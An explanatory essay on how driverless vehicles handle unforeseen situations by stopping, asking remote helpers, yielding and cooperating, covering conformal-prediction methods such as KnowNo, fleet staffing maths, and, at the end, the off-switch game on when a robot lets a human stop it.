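# How autonomous vehicles handle unexpected situations by asking for help, yielding, negotiating and communicating intent

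## Why driverless vehicles need help from others

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or lorry in which hardware and software do all the driving and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. The American company Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other cities. Designers have prepared these vehicles for most of the situations they encounter. In the rest, a vehicle can often get further with help from someone else, such as someone working remotely, a police officer in the road or the driver coming the other way. Delivery robots on pavements have much the same difficulty.

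A driverless car may come up behind a lorry that has stopped in the only lane on their side of a two-way street. The car's cameras and laser scanners can measure the lorry's size and distance and detect its hazard lights, but they cannot detect why it has stopped. The lorry may have broken down, in which case it will be there for an hour and the car should pass it on the wrong side of the road. Its driver may be unloading and back in two minutes. It may be the last vehicle in a queue that stretches out of sight round the bend, in which case a car that pulls out will face oncoming traffic with no gap to return to. Or there may have been a collision in front of it, with people standing where a passing car would go. These four situations look much alike from behind. Waiting gives the car some evidence, because a queue eventually moves, but it also blocks the street.

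This is a normal kind of hard case. Motional's *Smart Choices*, a robotaxi company's account of its own practice, puts a vehicle parked illegally across the travel lanes among the 1% of situations that are not routine. (The 99% for the rest reads more like a figure of speech than a measurement.)

Even if designers wrote a rule for each of the four causes, they could not write one for every situation, because circumstances combine in too many ways. One lorry may have a man beside it waving cars past, who could be its driver or a bystander, and another may be standing on a level crossing. The computer scientist Seng Loke (2021), in *Designed to Cooperate*, thinks it unlikely that tests of urban robots could ever anticipate every scenario. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) lists what a pavement robot would have to consider before claiming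 right of way: whether the person approaching is elderly or disabled, how urgent the cargo is, how crowded the path is, and whether another route exists. A vehicle may also be unprepared for common situations. Philip Koopman (2026), a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, defines an edge case for physical AI as something that training has not covered well enough, however common it may seem to people, so even a parked lorry can be one.

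Human drivers have no complete list of unexpected situations either, so they improvise with one another. One driver edges towards the centre line, an oncoming driver slows and flashes the headlights, and a delivery man holds up two fingers to mean two minutes. At a junction where the traffic lights have failed, a driver pulls forward from the side road, someone on the main road lets them in, and three more cars follow before the gap closes. Much of this depends on signals that machines use badly. Ulbrich, Grossjohann and colleagues (2015), in *Structuring Cooperative Behavior Planning Implementations for Automated Driving*, judged that the vehicles of the time were far from being able to read a driver's head pose or hand signals reliably. Perception has improved a great deal since then, but recognising a wave is still easier than working out what the person waving wants and whether they have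 the authority to direct traffic.

### What counts as a safe stop

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard known as J3016. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the system is designed for, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. J3016 has six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures and limits, so no human needs to respond. Level 5 is Level 4 without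 the restriction to an operational design domain.

Unexpected situations can occur within a vehicle's operational design domain. The lorry stands on an ordinary street in daylight, and J3016's example of a vehicle that needs help is one that encounters unannounced roadworks within its domain.

The default for situations the designers did not list is the *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state to which the system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system must be able to reach it without human help. J3016 leaves its form open, so the vehicle may stop in its current travel path, move out of the traffic lane, or drive back to the depot.

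Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who has written on these definitions for years, thinks this is too loose. In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), he proposed splitting the concept in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the automated driving system can reach given every constraint, including its own faults. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state it ought to reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of its own faults. Under Smith's proposal, the expected condition requires the vehicle at least to stop outside any active traffic lane, unless the road or the vehicle's mechanics prevent it.

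Three cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the vehicle cannot roll to the shoulder. In the second, a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. In both cases, stopping in the lane is the most anyone could ask, so it meets both definitions. In the third, a collision with a deer destroys key sensors, and the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may still be the best the system can do, but the vehicle itself could have reached the shoulder, so the automated driving system has failed. Smith adds that such a failure does not always deserve blame.

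Smith argues that the definition of Level 4 becomes circular without a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. Level 4 systems differ from Level 3 systems in reliably achieving that condition, so if any stop a system can manage counts, every system that reliably stops is Level 4. Level 3 would disappear, although the classic Level 3 feature stops in its lane when the human fails to respond. After Waymo's robotaxis stopped in San Francisco intersections during a power cut in December 2025, Smith applied the point to vehicles waiting for remote help in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A vehicle that keeps moving safely while it waits, or reaches a minimal risk condition, is Level 4, but one that merely pauses in an active lane, in a way that a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3.

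For a car stopped behind the lorry, the result of that test depends on how long it waits. Any driver would stop for a few seconds, but one who could see a clear road alongside would not wait ten minutes. A car that waits that long because its software cannot decide what to do falls below Smith's minimum standard.

The industry has resisted a minimum requirement of this sort. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an interim document, says that stopping in path is sometimes the preferred action and sometimes the only possible one, for instance in heavy, slow traffic. Smith would accept much of that, but not the consortium's view that a fault in the automated driving system itself is an acceptable reason to stop there. Smith also concedes that the proposal has a practical weakness, because nobody can draw a clean line between the driving system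 and the rest of the vehicle. It is unclear, for example, whether a brake actuator is part of the driving system. Under J3016, a level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so one bad stop does not demote a Level 4 vehicle, and a Level 3 label does not mean that a vehicle is unsafe.

The automation level still matters because it determines the humans' role. At Level 4, the vehicle reaches a safe state without help, and a person only helps it resume the trip. At Level 3, a qualified person must be ready to step in, so safe operation depends on staffing, response times and a working radio link.

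Stopping can itself cause problems. Tandon (2026) and four co-authors analysed publicly documented incidents and found that vehicles falling back to a stop had obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency crews and created access problems for passengers and pedestrians. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how to leave a minimal risk condition, compares stopping places. On the hard shoulder, the risk is only slightly above the accepted threshold, and a remote operator can leave the vehicle there while deciding what to do next. In a live lane, the operator may have to choose between leaving the vehicle where it is and moving it, with an unacceptable risk of harm either way.

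### Advice from a distance and driving from a distance

*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a distant human gives while the vehicle keeps doing the driving. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle that stops for a large object in its lane. An assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. *Remote driving* means that the distant human steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, with authority to overrule the automated driving system. The industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium makes the same distinction, describing remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle (AVSC, 2023). Under J3016, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, because the officer only changes the conditions to which the system responds.

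Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, doubts that the clear formal distinction between remote assistance and remote driving holds in practice. Some assistants interpret ambiguous hand gestures, or decide when a vehicle should start moving after two vehicles arrive together at a one-lane bridge. The assistant at the bridge doesn't operate the pedals but does decide the timing, which is the safety-critical part of the manoeuvre. Companies now treat the job as skilled work. A best practice that AVSC (2026) published in August covers training, qualification, refresher courses and the design of the assistant's screen. The J3016 standard discourages calling vehicles like these "autonomous" and uses "cooperative" for systems that depend on communication with outsiders for important functions.

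### Six ways of drawing on others

The car behind the lorry can *ask* for help by sending a request to a *helper*, who is any human who answers, whether a remote assistant, a passenger or a passer-by. It can *obey an override*, which is an instruction from a person with authority that replaces what the vehicle would otherwise do, such as a police officer directing it down the wrong side of the road. It can also *yield*, which means giving up priority to another road user whether or not the rules require it.

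It can also broadcast its planned route or manoeuvre so that others do not have to predict it. This is called *intent sharing*. It is usually done through *V2X*, which is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or people. An *external display* uses lights, text or sound on the outside of the vehicle to reach people without a receiver. *Negotiating* requires communication in both directions. When vehicles negotiate by radio, they exchange messages to request, accept, refuse or cancel a joint manoeuvre, which is called *manoeuvre coordination*. The car can also copy other drivers. If three drivers in a row go round the lorry and none comes back, the lorry is probably not in a queue.

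SAE International has a second standard, J3216, for cooperation between machines. It has four classes, ordered by how much cooperation each involves. The EU-funded CCAM Taxonomy's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024) reproduces their 2021 wording.

| Class | The message in brief | What the receiver must do | At the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, status sharing | "Here I am, and here is what I see" | Nothing | The car reports a blocked lane |
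| B, intent sharing | "This is what I plan to do" | Nothing | The car announces that it will pull out |
| C, agreement seeking | "Let's do this together" | Accept or reject the plan | The car proposes that an oncoming vehicle wait |
| D, prescriptive | "I will do as directed" | Comply | The road authority orders vehicles onto another street |

Broadcasting belongs in Class B, or in Class A when the message concerns what the vehicle has detected. Class A covers the present, according to its glossary entry, *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), while Class B covers the future. Negotiating belongs in Class C. *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) distinguishes Class C from Class B by whose plan is in the message, since a vehicle may propose what somebody else should do only in Class C. An override is Class D if it arrives by radio from a body that the vehicle has a standing arrangement to obey.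 According to *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), that body can be a transport authority or a fleet's own operations centre.

The other strategies fit the standard badly. Yielding and copying need no message. Ordinary remote assistance gives advice to a vehicle that still makes its own driving decisions, so it lacks the compliance that defines Class D. *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) notes that turn signals and human gestures also fall outside the standard, and by the same logic so do external displays. The scheme therefore leaves out most of what human drivers do around a stopped lorry. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), says it does not mean to suggest that automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe, and in Classes B and C every vehicle must drive competently whatever the others do.

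### Whether machines should cooperate first

Loke goes further. Machines with different owners will compete for the same kerbs, walkways and parking spaces, and Loke argues that their makers should build them to try cooperation first and consider alternatives only if it runs into problems. Under this approach, which borrows from Kant, each machine chooses the action that would be best if all of them took it, rather than its best reply to what the others are doing.

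Loke illustrates this with the Stag Hunt, a standard game. Two hunters who go after a stag together get *p* each. A hunter who goes after a rabbit gets *q* whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets *r*, where *p* > *q* > *r*. If both hunters ask the Kantian question, they choose the stag and each get *p*, the highest payoff. If the rabbit is worth more than the stag, both do better by asking the Kantian question than by following "cooperate first". Loke therefore distinguishes the two principles and limits "cooperate first" to settings that resemble the original game.

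A single machine, however, cannot choose for the pair. If the other party cooperates with probability *x*, hunting the stag yields *xp* + (1 − *x*)*r* on average, compared with a guaranteed *q*, so it is the better choice only when *x* is greater than (*q* − *r*)/(*p* − *r*). If *p*, *q* and *r* are 4, 3 and 0, the other party must cooperate more than three times in four. A vehicle that has never met the other machine, or its maker's software, has little basis for estimating *x*. Loke grants that a cooperative machine may lose out to one that is faulty or malicious, and that cooperation can be right and still leave the individual worse off. Ulbrich and colleagues had noticed a related weakness in negotiation. A bus running late could truthfully report that waiting would put it at a serious disadvantage, but every vehicle gains by exaggerating its disadvantage, and negotiation might not work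 without some penalty for doing so.

Two driverless cars that meet at the gap beside the lorry face a further problem, because one must go and the other must wait. No single action is right for both, so the Kantian question helps only if its answer is a rule, such as "the car nearer the gap goes first", and both cars use the same rule.

Loke's case is strongest where the problem recurs and the parties have agreed on messages beforehand. An earlier review, *Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Loke, 2018), describes work in which cars that coordinated their routes when they met at intersections arrived up to 30% sooner than if all had taken the shortest route. Other studies in the review still found gains when only 40% to 70% of vehicles took part. In one set of simulations, simply sharing news of free parking spaces barely shortened the search and sometimes lengthened it, whereas negotiating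 over spaces inside a car park cut parking time by up to 25%. When a lorry has stopped for no visible reason, the problem is not a recurring one and the parties have no agreed messages for it.

Each kind of evidence about these strategies has limits. Mathematical models can be used to prove that a strategy works under stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold on a given street. Simulations can cover a million encounters, but only variations on situations a programmer thought of. Experiments with people show how pedestrians read a display or how quickly a helper answers, though usually in short sessions with volunteers who know they are in a study. Field records include surprises that nobody anticipated, but they contain only what a company or an authority chose to record, and they can't show what would have happened with a different strategy.

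## Models of asking for help

### From stopping to moving again

A vehicle usually requests remote assistance when its software cannot settle on a safe and legal way forward. A Motional robotaxi comes to a safe stop, and staff in the dispatch centre respond if it doesn't move off again. Motional says this typically happens because something is blocking a sensor or because the only way past would break a traffic rule, such as the rule against crossing a lane divider. By this point the software has usually generated several possible manoeuvres, and the human agent helps to choose between them.

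According to Waymo's company post *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live video from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of everything the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video, which would help with the stopped lorry, because the previous half-minute may show whether its driver got out. Most communication is by question and answer. At a construction site with oddly placed cones, the software may ask which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent can answer, tell the vehicle to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. At Motional, drawing a path is one of the tools agents use most.

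Both companies' vehicles check the agent's answer before acting on it. Waymo's software keeps assessing the road while it waits, then weighs the agent's input against what the sensors detect. The car may stay stopped despite the advice, and if it cannot resume, a roadside crew collects it. Motional's software rejects paths that mount a kerb or cut across a car park. It also checks again before the car moves, because a pedestrian may have stepped out in the seconds the agent spent drawing the path.

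This final check protects against some mistakes much better than others. The sensors can detect a pedestrian in the proposed path whatever the agent said. If the agent misreads the cones and names the wrong lane, however, the software has little basis for objecting, since it asked precisely because it could not interpret the cones. The check therefore catches physical hazards and breaches of known rules, while the interpretation of the scene depends on the human. (How accurately people answer is a matter for experiments.)

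### Triggers and what they miss

*Remote Assistance for Autonomous Vehicles in Predetermined Situations* (Fairfield, Herbach and Furman, 2021), a Waymo patent application, gives a fuller and unusually explicit account of what triggers a request for help. The method dates from a first filing in 2014. Patent applications describe what inventors want to protect, so the method may differ from what Waymo's cars do today.

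The designers list in advance the situations in which the vehicle will ask for help. A situation belongs on the list if the vehicle can detect it, ask a helper a useful question about it, and interpret the answer automatically. Examples include left turns across oncoming traffic, lane blockages, temporary stop signs, broken traffic lights, accident sites and people directing traffic. The list can vary with the place, the weather and the version of the vehicle. Fairfield and colleagues want to keep it short because every request delays the trip and uses bandwidth and a helper's time.

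A vehicle behind the lorry would send a request containing the name of the situation ("lane blocked"), the software's model of the street and a live video. The request could also list possible actions, such as waiting, passing on the left or turning round, and set a deadline for the answer. The helper's screen shows how old the video is. If the delay is too long to trust the answer, the vehicle can send the request again, and it can override an instruction to proceed if it then detects oncoming traffic. A passenger can answer some requests, for example by telling a taxi to roll forward a few feet before the doors open. The vehicle can also send the same request to both a human and a more powerful computer elsewhere, in case one of them responds too slowly.

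Some requests for help are predictable. A left turn is part of the planned route, so the vehicle can warn the control centre before it reaches the junction. It cannot give advance warning of a temporary stop sign.

The method's weakness is that a list cannot include situations nobody thought of. Fairfield and colleagues include a broad entry for any scenario where it is unclear who should go first, but the software must still detect that the order is unclear. Their claims also describe a different trigger, under which the vehicle holds its position and sends video if its confidence in making a turn falls below a threshold. A threshold can catch situations nobody listed, but only if the software's confidence falls when the software is wrong, which may not happen if the scene resembles something familiar. For example, a car that confidently classifies a flooded street as merely wet would not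 ask for help under either trigger.

A vehicle that asks for help must also be able to interpret the answer. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that designers must formalise guidance so that the vehicle can do this safely and without ambiguity. Formalising "proceed" or a line on a map is easy, but it is much harder to formalise "wait until the man with the rope has finished, then follow the van", which might be the right answer to a situation nobody has seen before.

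People can also start the exchange. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes assistance that the automated driving system requests from assistance that the remote operator initiates. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) proposes a design in which a fleet manager who notices odd behaviour can call in an operator even if the vehicle has reported nothing. The vehicle also sends a request automatically when it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, the movement that brings it to a safe stop. A fleet manager can catch some of the cases that a list misses, but only if someone is watching the right vehicle, and remote assistance is meant to let one person serve many vehicles.

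### When a question is worth the wait

Decision theory offers a more general trigger than a list. A vehicle should ask when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the cost of asking and waiting. Suppose that passing the lorry is a mistake with probability *p* and that the mistake would cost *H*. Let *c* be the cost of the helper's attention, *w* the cost of each minute of delay and *T* the response time in minutes. If passing is the best unaided choice, the vehicle should ask when

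*pH* > *c* + *wT*.

A fuller version would add to the right-hand side the loss that remains because helpers sometimes answer wrongly.

Suppose a mistaken pass counts as a loss of 200 units, and the helper's attention and each minute of delay count as a loss of one unit each. If an answer takes a minute, asking loses 2 units, and the vehicle should ask whenever *p* is above 1%. If an answer takes 20 minutes, asking loses 21 units and the threshold rises to 10.5%. The vehicle would therefore accept about ten times as much risk when the helpers are overwhelmed as when they can answer quickly. A designer can prevent this by capping the risk a vehicle may accept, however long the delay. Vehicles then stay where they are during a long wait and hold up the traffic behind them.

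The rule also depends on *p*, which the vehicle's own software estimates. In an unfamiliar situation, *p* is the number most likely to be wrong. If the software estimates the risk of passing at 0.5% when it is really 30%, the vehicle goes ahead without asking, and nothing in the formula reveals the error.

### KnowNo and conformal prediction

One response is to check the software's confidence against its record. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this with a method called KnowNo. They built it for robots that plan with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and tested it on robot arms rather than vehicles. In their main example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The procedure has four steps:

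1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, for an action not on the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
3. The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
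4. If a single option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses from those that remain, or supplies the missing action if the answer is E.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. Ren and colleagues collected 400 calibration scenarios and labelled the right option in each, which took 1.5 to 4 hours. They then scored each scenario as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option.

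Suppose the designer wants the right option to survive step 3 in at least 85% of cases. The software sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st (401 × 0.85, rounded up). If that score is 0.8, the threshold is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A robot with confidence 0.55 in the plastic bowl and 0.35 in the metal one keeps both options, because both exceed the threshold, and asks for help. If its confidences are 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains, so it acts without asking.

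The guarantee follows from a short argument. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands at or below position 341 is therefore at least 341/401, which is just over 85%, and whenever it does, the right option is in the set. In symbols, where *C*(*x*) is the set the software keeps for scenario *x*, *y* is the right option and *ε* is the permitted error rate,

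P(*y* ∈ *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *ε*.

If the person always chooses correctly and the robot can carry out the action, this also guarantees a minimum task success rate. Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more strictly, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular calibration set the robot is using. For tasks with several steps, where each action changes what the robot faces next, they calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by the robot's lowest confidence in a correct step.

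The argument holds even for a poor language model, which produces larger sets and so makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had an odd bias towards the letters D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, above the 85% target, but the rate of requests for help rose from 67% to 86%.

In simulated tasks with ambiguous instructions, KnowNo came closer overall to its 85% target success rate than the alternatives. One of these, Simple Set, uses the model's confidence scores without adjusting them and adds options until their combined score passes a chosen level. Across the experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than such baselines. It was also tested in 50 trials in which a real robot arm sorted toy food, with a target success rate of 75%. KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help at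 58% of the steps, while Simple Set completed 72% and asked at 72% of the steps. A robot that never asked completed 38%.

Those rates of asking are high partly because Ren and colleagues deliberately made the tasks ambiguous. A robotaxi that asked at every second decision would be useless, but the results show that asking can roughly double the success rate and that calibration lets a designer choose the error rate in advance. The guarantee covers only the choice of action. In a kitchen test with a mobile robot, 87% of the plans were right but only 76% of the tasks succeeded, because the robot could not always carry out the right plan. The guarantee also assumes that the description of the scene is accurate, so it would not hold for a car that has mistaken a person for a traffic cone.

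### When the new case is unlike the old ones

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. The technical condition is *exchangeability*, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the order of the scores changes. This means that nothing should statistically distinguish the new case from the calibration cases. A blocked lane on an ordinary day may satisfy this if the calibration set contains hundreds of blocked lanes, but a lorry stopped on a level crossing during a power cut probably does not. The software may still happen to be unsure and ask for help there, but the 85% guarantee no longer applies.

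A system can also break the condition by changing itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction* describes how, when groups of machines update their safety margins, the updates change the machines' behaviour and therefore the distribution of future scores. A fleet that receives new driving software has a similar problem, because the old calibration describes situations that the old software got into.

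Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If one kind of situation makes up a tenth of the cases, the software could leave out the right option in all of them and still reach 85% overall by including it in about 94% of the rest. The surprises that matter most on the road are rare, so the average can hide failures to handle them.

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, tested how well conformal thresholds work when test cases differ from the calibration cases. They used a robot arm in a toy kitchen, controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. They calibrated conformal thresholds to miss at most 20% of the steps at which the robot needed help. On familiar tasks one version caught 82% of those steps, as intended, but only about a third of its alarms were justified. When the objects were new to the robot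 or in new positions, the conformal methods still caught most failures, but they raised so many false alarms that their accuracy was close to chance.

In that experiment, unfamiliar cases mostly made the robot ask for help too often. That is safer than asking too rarely, but it isn't assured, because a case that left the model confidently wrong would make the robot fail to ask for help it needed. Karli and colleagues got better results by training a small neural network to track how the model's uncertainty changes during a movement. On familiar tasks, the network caught 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its alarms were right. It also got worse on unfamiliar arrangements, and it comes with no guarantee. However, versions trained on the real kitchen transferred well to a simulator with quite different tasks.

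*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses another gap in KnowNo, which assumes that the robot can perform whatever action it selects. The system samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A model then chooses among these descriptions and a "none of the above" option. If several outcomes remain plausible, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm. The distinction also applies to driving, where a helper can answer "which lane is closed?" in a few seconds, but a car that can't free itself needs a crew.

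The distinction also saved effort. In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene for 6% of the robot's running time, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as a single time step, which favours their method somewhat. The 40 test cases came from the same distribution as the 80 calibration cases, so the experiment doesn't test how the method handles situations unlike those it was calibrated on. The same limitation applies to the efficiency results in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), which compared ways of asking which object a person means. Its newer conformal methods were more accurate than KnowNo at every limit on the number of questions.

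Calibration is useful for the many situations that are ambiguous but familiar. For new situations, it offers a reasonable guess at when to ask, but the coverage figure does not apply because it was derived from other situations. False alarms are also a problem in a fleet, where each unnecessary question occupies a helper who could be answering a necessary one. Laboratory trials with one robot and one patient human do not reveal this problem.

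### How many helpers a fleet needs

The burden of asking for help can rise sharply. For example, if 40 helpers serve 1,000 vehicles and each request takes one minute to handle, the helpers can deal with at most 40 requests a minute. These figures are illustrative; real staffing and response times come from regulators' and companies' records.

Suppose first that each vehicle drives for an average of 30 minutes between getting an answer and making its next request. The fleet then makes about 32 requests a minute (1,000/31), and the helpers are busy about 80% of the time. If the requests arrive independently and the handling times vary randomly around one minute, roughly one request in ten has to wait about eight seconds for a free helper.

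Now suppose that the vehicles need help every 5 minutes. They would produce 167 requests a minute if somebody answered at once, which is four times what the helpers can handle. A queue builds up until so many vehicles are standing still that the rest generate only 40 requests a minute. Each vehicle then goes round a cycle of driving, waiting and being helped. With 1,000 vehicles in the cycle and 40 completing it every minute, one cycle takes 1000/40 = 25 minutes. Five of those are driving, so the response time, including the minute of help itself, is

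1000/40 − 5 = 20 minutes.

At any moment 800 of the 1,000 vehicles are standing still.

| Driving time between requests | Response time | Vehicles stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | about 1 minute | about 32 |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 600 |
| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 800 |

Demand equals capacity at 24 minutes, so a fleet that works smoothly at 30 minutes becomes saturated if that time falls by one-fifth. A software update that makes vehicles slightly more cautious, or an afternoon of heavy rain, could cause such a drop.

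The first scenario also assumed that vehicles ask for help for unrelated reasons. One is stuck behind a lorry while another has encountered an unfamiliar sign, so fluctuations in the number of requests partly cancel. With an average of 32 vehicles needing help, the standard deviation is just under 6, and 40 helpers leave a reasonable reserve. If the requests are correlated, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*, where *N* is the number of vehicles and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. For 1,000 vehicles and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is about 51 and the standard deviation rises to about 40. The average is still 32, but it is almost no use for deciding how many helpers to employ.

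A power cut that disables the traffic lights, as in San Francisco in December 2025, is an extreme case. If it stopped 300 of the 1,000 vehicles at once and the helpers answered in order, the last of the 300 would wait seven and a half minutes. The queue would take more than 20 minutes to clear because the other vehicles would keep sending requests. These figures assume that each affected vehicle asks only once. With the lights still out, it will reach another dark junction a few minutes later and ask again, which moves the fleet towards the bottom row of the table. An event that is new to the software is especially likely to cause many requests at once, since every car runs the same software and fails to interpret the same thing.

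Companies can choose which requests to answer first. Motional gives priority to crashes and encounters with emergency vehicles, and also considers whether a passenger is on board, how long the car has been stuck and whether it is just in a traffic jam. This ranking gets urgent requests answered sooner, but the helpers still finish 40 requests a minute.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, analysed requests for help that arrive in batches. In the system they had in mind, a vehicle that expects trouble creates many tasks at once by simulating several possible futures and sending each to a different helper, so that it has an answer ready whichever one occurs. In an ordinary call centre, fluctuations smooth out as the volume of independent calls grows, but Daw and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen as batches grow. With large batches, the queue behaves like a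 reservoir that fills suddenly and drains steadily, and the number of helpers has to grow in proportion to the batch size.

Daw and colleagues also point out that a manager has to choose between targeting the chance that at least some of a batch of requests gets immediate attention and the chance that all of it does. The two targets are identical when requests come singly. For 300 cars at dark junctions, only the second takes every passenger into account. Using public data, including California's 2018 reports on how often test vehicles needed a human, they still found remote centres far more efficient than a safety driver in every car. The saving comes from sharing helpers, which works worst when a single cause makes many cars need help at once.

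### Reducing the need to ask

An alternative to hiring more helpers is to reduce the number of requests. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, modelled how vehicles could reduce one another's requests when joining a motorway. The humans in the model take control of the vehicle during a difficult merge, so their job is remote driving rather than remote assistance.

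A supervisor steps in when both the merging vehicle and a vehicle on the motorway could reach the merge point within a few seconds. Hickert and colleagues use 5 to 8 seconds, the time people needed in one setting to take over a vehicle safely. They calculate how far each vehicle could get in that time *t* if it accelerated as hard as possible:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*²,

where *v* is its speed and *a* its maximum acceleration. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared could cover 198 metres in 6 seconds, so it counts as a possible conflict if it is anywhere within 198 metres of the merge point. This is deliberately cautious, and it sends many harmless merges to a supervisor.

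A merge can't wait in a queue. If all *k* supervisors are busy, the vehicle merges unsupervised, and the share of cases in which this happens is given by a standard formula from telephone engineering:

*P* = (*r*ᵏ/*k*!) / (1 + *r* + *r*²/2! + … + *r*ᵏ/*k*!),

where *r* is the number of supervisors who would be busy on average if there were always enough. The formula is very sensitive to *r*. With 45 supervisors and *r* = 45, they cover about 89% of cases. If *r* falls to 20, they cover more than 99.9999%. Anything that roughly halves the need for supervision can thus make failures of cover tens of thousands of times rarer.

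Hickert and colleagues compare three kinds of automated vehicle on the motorway. Unconnected ones send nothing, so a merging vehicle has to treat them as cautiously as it treats human drivers. Connected but non-cooperative ones send their planned path, so the merging vehicle only has to avoid the short stretch of road they will occupy instead of the long stretch they might reach. Cooperative ones also adjust their speed to leave a gap, which holds back the human drivers behind them. In one example, each human-driven car has a 10% chance of being within reach of the merge point. Five cooperative vehicles scattered at random lower that to 7.8%, and the reduction is larger if human drivers tend to bunch up behind them.

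The main results assume that 10,000 vehicles an hour enter a road network and that each merge takes 15 to 60 seconds of a supervisor's time. When 30% of vehicles are automated, the same team of supervisors covers 99.9999% of the merges that need supervision if those vehicles cooperate, and just over 90% if they don't. Electronics For You, a trade magazine, gives the ratio in the cooperative case as one supervisor to 47 vehicles. As automation spreads, the number of supervisors needed rises if the vehicles are unconnected and tends to fall if they cooperate, although supervision is hardest when the road holds roughly equal numbers of human and automated drivers, a stage that any growing fleet would have to pass through.

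These percentages measure supervisor availability, not the safety of the merge. A supervised vehicle can still crash, and most unsupervised merges would end safely because the trigger is so cautious. The model also assumes single-lane roads, free-flowing traffic, good radio links and vehicles that arrive independently of one another. Hickert and colleagues leave to later work the question of how slowing down for others affects traffic. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) later proposed a data-informed simulation framework for such supervision in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*.

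The model explicitly excludes unforeseen events. A merge is the sort of situation that belongs on Waymo's list, since it is common, easy to recognise and visible on the route in advance, and it is clear how other vehicles could help. None of this holds for the stopped lorry, where a cooperative car behind has no more information about what is happening than the car in front. Cooperation can still help indirectly, because supervisors who spend less time on merges have more time for the lorry.

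## Models of obeying instructions and giving way

When a helper answers, the vehicle still has to determine how much to rely on the answer. It may also receive an override it didn't request. In both cases the human's judgement can conflict with the software's decision, and either may be wrong.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot has a reason to let a human stop it. The robot is considering an action that would be worth an amount *U* to the human. The human knows *U*, while the robot knows only how likely its different values are. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, and it has three options:

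- act at once, which yields *U*;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (*U*) or switch the robot off (0).

If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options. The human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so the robot keeps the gains and avoids the losses. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

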